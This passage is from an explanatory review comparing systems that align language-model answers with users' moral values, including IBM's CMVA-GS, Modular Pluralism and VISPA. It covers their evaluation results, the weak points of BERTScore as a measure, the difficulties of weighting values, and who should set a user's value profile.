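Neither successor takes a user's profile as input. If two people with opposite values ask MCF-CVA the same question, it chooses their answers in the same way, using weights that depend on the diversity between lists of scores. Both systems draw on several values, but they don't adapt to the user's own values, which is what made the original problem contextual. Restoring this looks feasible, since a user's profile could supply the weights in the fusion step. Wu and colleagues mention dynamic weighting of the foundations as future work.

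### How much of the gain comes from short answers

To find out which parts of MCF-CVA matter, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table gives the resulting BERTScores.

| Version | One pair of claims | Two pairs of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion chooses, GPT-4.1 nano merges | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Fusion chooses, no merging | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| Random choice, GPT-4.1 nano merges | 0.883 | 0.870 |

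Merging the agents' whole answers, without splitting them first, scored 0.862, lower than the fairness, loyalty and sanctity agents each scored alone. Merging whole answers is the basic idea of the 2024 design, but CVA-GS used an aggregator trained for the task and this version did not.

Picking two claims at random raised the score to 0.883, higher than CVA-GS-DYN's 0.875. Random selection ignores which values matter, so the improvement can't come from better moral balance and probably comes from shorter answers. MIC's reference answers are short, and each extra claim adds words with no good match in the reference, which lowers precision. Going from one pair to two lowered the score in every row, and Wu and colleagues suggest the short references as a reason. Cutting the answer down to two random claims accounts for a little over two-fifths of the total rise from 0.862 to 0.910.

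The rest comes from choosing the claims well. Length doesn't explain it, because the random and chosen versions both use one pair. It is less clear what the fusion step selects for. In the recycling case, it chose a claim that pollution would be higher and another that recycling conserves the environment. The second came from the fairness agent but has nothing to do with fairness. GPT-4.1 nano had also added a point about reusing materials that the agent never made. The fusion step left out the claims about public authority, shared responsibility and purity. The resulting answer is sensible and close to the reference, but it shows little about how to combine five moral perspectives.

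This is a problem for any system that tries to serve a user with several values, because an answer that covers three of them will tend to score worse than one that covers only the value in the reference. Adding safety advice can also lower the score. In the ComVas example, the merged answer left out the care agent's warning to take a suicide threat seriously, and restoring it could have had this effect.

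Ziems and colleagues' own experiments show how far these metrics can depart from human judgement. Their models had a different task, writing the rule of thumb that applies to a conversation, and each rule was scored by its best match among three human-written ones. A rule picked at random scored 89.6 out of 100 on BERTScore, and their best model scored 93.5. Rules are short and similar in form, so the high random score doesn't carry over directly to full answers, but it shows how much a shared format can raise the score.

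People also rated how relevant the rules were, from 1 to 5. The table compares random rules with rules retrieved from the most similar training conversation and rules generated by the best-rated version of the language model BART.

| Method | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Human rating of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rule | 26.2 | 89.6 | 2.37 |
| Retrieved rule | 33.1 | 91.0 | 3.65 |
| BART | 39.4 | 91.9 | 2.44 |

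BART scored higher than retrieval on both automatic metrics, ROUGE and BERTScore, but people rated its rules hardly more relevant than random ones. Automatic scores and human ratings agreed more closely elsewhere, and the model with the highest automatic scores was also among those people rated most relevant. Still, with a disagreement this large in one case, a higher ROUGE or BERTScore can't establish better moral alignment without human ratings to support it.

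Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore misses aspects of value alignment and call human evaluation "essential" for future work. Asking people which answer is better would help, but to test contextual alignment, raters would need to fill in a moral profile and then choose blind between an answer written for their profile and one written for someone else's.

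## How it compares with other ways of serving differing values

Pluralistic alignment is the wider effort to make AI serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues divided it into three aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which appeared a month before the IBM paper.

An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question, or one answer that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers according to a chosen value, culture or school of thought. A distributional model matches the spread of views in a population, so if 30 per cent of a country would answer yes to a survey question, the model answers yes 30 per cent of the time. A distributional model is useful for simulating surveys but risky for giving advice, because it would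 repeat a harmful view as often as people hold it.

CMVA-GS is a steerable system that adjusts its answers to a moral profile. The ComVas screen also displays each agent's answer, which brings it close to the Overton aim of showing the full range of reasonable answers. It falls short because no agent represents personal liberty, and many people would accept an argument based on that value.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring steerability with human ratings or with a reward model for each value. Dognin and colleagues had such reward models but report scores only for the separate agents. Scoring the merged answers too would have given a rough check on whether they followed the user's profile.

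### One model for everyone, or one blended model

The simplest alternative is to train a single model to follow one set of written principles, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised it around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and taking care over the work and those it affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

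This is more flexible than single-value alignment. A new subsection of the Spec explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person wants. Users therefore don't have to know how much weight they give to loyalty, which few people could quantify, and the model can respond to the situation as well as the person. However, users have no list of weights to inspect and correct.

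Another approach is to train a separate model for each preference and then merge the models' parameters. Jang and colleagues proposed this in *Personalized Soups* (2023). In its simplest form, if θ₁ to θ₅ are the parameters of five models, the merged model for a user with profile c is

θ(c) = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c₅θ₅,

with weights that sum to one. Only one model then has to run for each question. IBM could have tried this with its own agents, which all started as copies of the same model, without training an aggregator at all.

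Jang's method and IBM's both split preferences into dimensions and combine them to suit the user. IBM's differs mainly in using moral values and in merging texts instead of parameters. Merging texts has the advantage that a user can compare the five answers, whereas a merged model produces only one. Dognin and colleagues cite Jang's paper and acknowledge that it achieves personalised alignment, but they overstate the difference when they claim that none of the work they cite considers contextual value alignment.

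### A main model with advisers

The closest relative of CMVA-GS is the system that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built around a main model and six smaller "community" models. They fine-tuned each community model on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. The main model needs no further training and can be a commercial one whose weights are secret. It uses the community models in a different way for each aim:

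- **Overton:** all six comment on the question, and the main model summarises their comments.
- **Steerable:** the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on it.
- **Distributional:** the main model works out its answer probabilities once for each comment, then averages them using weights such as each party's share of registered voters.

Feng and colleagues report that this increased coverage of different values by 68.5 per cent on average. They tested steering partly by asking whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. With ChatGPT as the main model, accuracy was 73.0 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent when they simply prompted ChatGPT to reflect diverse values. Accuracy in predicting how a demographic group would answer survey questions rose from 53.1 to 56.4 per cent.

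These tests steer towards one attribute at a time. A user who values care and authority equally would be harder to serve, because Modular Pluralism's steerable mode picks only one comment. CMVA-GS at least gives its aggregator all five answers and the whole profile. But adding a community to Modular Pluralism means training one small model, while adding a sixth value to CMVA-GS would also require retraining the aggregator.

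Modular Pluralism did worse on health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 13,600 situations and 5,200 multiple-choice questions on which people's values lead them to disagree. It measured Overton pluralism by using a classifier to estimate what share of the values relevant to a situation appeared in the answer. Plain prompting beat Modular Pluralism with all eight of the main models that had ordinary alignment training. With their unaligned versions, Modular Pluralism came out ahead in two cases, LLaMA3-8B and ChatGPT. Prompting and the unmodified models also did best at steering, although Modular Pluralism was more competitive at matching the views of populations.

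Two replies followed, both co-authored by Shetty. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduced EthosAgents, which replaces the fixed communities with six personas that a language model invents for each situation, such as a "Public Health Steward" who reasons as a utilitarian. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) went further and changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

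VISPA starts with a list of 31 values drawn from psychology, cultural research, moral theory and AI safety. A classifier picks the six most relevant to the question. For each one, the system generates a separate comment while shifting the activations of a steering model:

ĥ = h + λv,

where h is the original activation, v is a direction associated with the value, and λ sets the strength of the push. Zheng and colleagues learned the directions from pairs of texts that differ only in their stance on the value. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, sets λ for each input. A main model then combines the comments or chooses between them. They steer towards one value at a time because combining several directions in one answer makes the output unstable. They call the method "training-free" because it involves no fine-tuning of language models, though they do train the directions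 and probes.

The coverage tables in the EthosAgents and VISPA papers omit plain prompting, even though it was the strongest existing method. The table below adds its results from VITAL. The figures are percentages of relevant values covered, all for aligned main models.

| Main model | Plain prompting | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
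| Gemma-7B | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

VISPA beats prompting with all seven models, by about five percentage points on average, while EthosAgents beats prompting with only three. VISPA's selection of values seems to matter less than its steering. With six values picked at random, coverage across the six open models averaged 34.7 per cent, compared with 36.7 for the selected values and 31.3 for prompting. In one example about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies, the classifier chose benevolence and justice but also "achievement", and nothing on its list matched the property rights and environmental protection in the reference set.

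VISPA's advantage is smallest at steering, the aim it shares with CMVA-GS. On Modular Pluralism's own tests with LLaMA2-13B, VISPA scored 37.3 per cent at steering, against 37.7 for EthosAgents and 34.5 for Modular Pluralism. It did much better at matching populations, where its distance from the real spread of views was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for EthosAgents and 0.56 for Modular Pluralism.

Wider coverage does not always make advice better. For the VITAL situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the prompted answer mentioned selflessness, access to healthcare and religious taboos, while Modular Pluralism's answer stressed professional medical advice. Shetty and colleagues use the case to show that prompting gives wider coverage. But someone who gives away their only kidney will need dialysis or a transplant to survive, so the medical advice is more important.

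A single model can also represent several values without advisers, at least when the aim is to cover a range of views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering more of a set of reference perspectives without repeating themselves. Their model with 3 billion parameters beat a modular system by 19.1 per cent in relative terms.

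The next table compares the designs when they serve a single user, so the entries for Modular Pluralism and VISPA describe their steerable modes.

| Design | What developers train | What runs at each question | Who chooses the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | One model | That model | OpenAI, with room for developers and users |
| Personalized Soups | One model per preference | One merged model | Developers choose the preferences; the user sets the mix |
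| CMVA-GS | Five agents and an aggregator | All six models | IBM chooses five values; the user weights them |
| Modular Pluralism | Six community models | All six and a main model | Developers choose the communities; the user names an attribute |
| VISPA | Directions and probes | A classifier, a steered model and a main model | Developers list 31 values; the classifier selects six; the user names an attribute |

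### A direct test of steering on MIC

None of these comparisons includes CMVA-GS, but a suitable test for it now exists. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, turned MIC into a multiple-choice test of whether a model follows a profile. They selected 336 of the 2,325 questions that had at least two different chatbot replies, so that every level of every value appeared at least eight times. They kept all six foundations, including liberty.

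Each reply has a score on each value, calculated from its three annotations. An annotation that tags the value adds 1 if the reply agrees with the annotator's rule and subtracts 1 if it disagrees. Any other annotation adds nothing. Adams and colleagues rescaled the totals, which run from −3 to 3, to between 0 and 1. The correct choice is the reply whose scores are closest to the user's list of desired scores.

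The proposed method, few-shot comparative regression, has a language model score all the replies on one value at a time, after seeing five similar examples with their scores. A simple formula then picks the reply whose scores are closest to the target. The alternative was to describe the target in a prompt and let the model choose a reply. The table shows accuracy averaged over 60 targets.

| Language model | Target described in a prompt | Few-shot comparative regression |
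|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Random guessing between two replies would be right half the time, so even the best result is modest. Using a model over twenty times larger hardly helped. Noise in MIC's foundation tags may be part of the reason. Accuracy also tended to fall as the target included more values, and CMVA-GS is meant to balance several values. Researchers could run this test on the aggregator by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the available replies.

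In IBM's formula, a weight of zero for care means that care doesn't matter, while in this test a target of zero means the reply should go against rules about care. But targets can select the compromise answer C in the hospital example, which the weighted sum never could. C scored 0.6 on both care and authority, so a user with the target (0.6, 0.6) would get it.

### Should the weights depend on the situation?

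Letting a user's weights vary with the situation would be an obvious improvement to IBM's formula, but some ways of doing it violate the weak Pareto principle in the way Szabo and Modgil found. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade has time to reach only one of two burning rooms. The left room contains insulin that many patients will need if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

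The robot combines two moral theories. Act utilitarianism judges actions by their predicted consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows a rule where one applies, here to save lives wherever possible, and otherwise relies on predictions. The robot starts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but its computer is too weak to predict consequences reliably. It therefore multiplies a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever the score depends on a prediction. Only the two-level score for the right room comes from a rule, so the robot does not reduce that weight. It then rescales the two weights for each room to sum to one.

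| Theory | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| **Weighted total** | **2.20** | | **2.61** | |

Both theories score the left room higher, but the right room has the higher overall score because most of its weight comes from the theory that gives higher scores to both rooms. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, best known from admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Departments there admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

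Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is acceptable and that it exposes the limits of methods that ignore context. Their general point is reasonable, but this example supports it poorly. The weights were adjusted because the robot can't trust its predictions about the left room. Both theories' scores for that room depend on predictions, so rescaling cancels the discount and leaves the room's total the same as with perfect predictions. The result changes only because the right room's total rises from 1.2 to 2.61.

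The violation also depends on giving the two rooms different weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for both, the left room scores 2.2 and the other scores 1.2. With 0.13 and 0.87 for both, the left room still scores higher, at 3.61 to 2.61. CMVA could therefore let a user's profile change from one question to the next, giving authority more weight at work than among friends, without violating the principle, as long as it used the same positive weights for every possible answer to a given question. However, this guarantee applies to the formula, which IBM's aggregator doesn't calculate when it writes an answer.

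The distance rule that Adams and colleagues use can violate the principle even without context. If the target is (0.6, 0.6), an answer that scores 1 on both values is further from it than answer A, which scores 0.9 and 0.3, so the rule would choose A even though A is worse on both values. This choice makes sense if the user wants a moderate amount of each value, but not if the target expresses how much the user cares about them.

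### Who should set the profile?

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish between combining the considerations that bear on a decision, such as care and authority, into one judgement (moral aggregation) and combining the judgements of different people (social aggregation). They argue that social aggregation can't avoid difficult moral choices, because someone has to decide whose views count and how to combine them.

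IBM's formula performs moral aggregation for one user at a time. Other people's judgements still shape the system, even though it appears to avoid social aggregation because it doesn't average different users' profiles. Users control the weights, but annotators' views determine what the reward models score as caring or loyal, and IBM decided to leave liberty off the list of values.

The main argument for letting users set the weights is autonomy. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, under which some matters should be up to the individual whatever the group prefers. For example, a person who thinks nudity is wrong may want their phone to block nude images, and a majority vote among other users would be a poor reason to refuse. Sen also showed that no method can always guarantee this freedom while meeting certain other reasonable conditions, so autonomy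 can't settle every case.

Explicit profiles also make the reasons for an answer easier to see. If the system follows the profile, a user who dislikes an answer can check which value had the most weight and adjust that weight. Szabo and Modgil suggest that people could work out their weights in conversation. In their example, an assistant reminds a holidaymaker that she usually looks for good-value hotels, and she replies that sustainability matters more this time because she will spend little time in her room. This is more realistic than expecting her to choose five numbers in advance, and the assistant can store her reasons.

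The case for limits is strongest when a decision affects other people. In IBM's factory example, the managers would set the profile, but the employees could lose their jobs. In the ComVas example, the user asks for advice, but his girlfriend's life is at risk. Neither the employees nor the girlfriend has any say in the weights. Baum and Slavkovik note that there may be good reasons to let a doctor or a representative of those affected block a decision in shared systems such as medical triage tools.

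Some users will also want to cause harm. Adams and colleagues warn that people could use methods like theirs to align models with malicious aims, and their own test rewards a model for following a target of zero on every moral value. Sorensen and colleagues support letting users steer a model towards many attributes "within an acceptable range", which would exclude hate speech, for example. They admit that choosing which attributes to allow may be subjective or arbitrary, so Varshney's objection to companies imposing their own values applies here too.

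That objection is a good reason to keep the limits few and public, but not to do without them. They could be applied as in Baum and Slavkovik's framework, which separates deciding which options are permissible from choosing among them. CMVA could first rule out answers that ignore a serious danger to someone, whatever the user's profile, and then use the user's weights to choose among the rest. For the suicide question, every permissible answer would include the warning to take the threat seriously, even for a user who had set the weight for care to zero.
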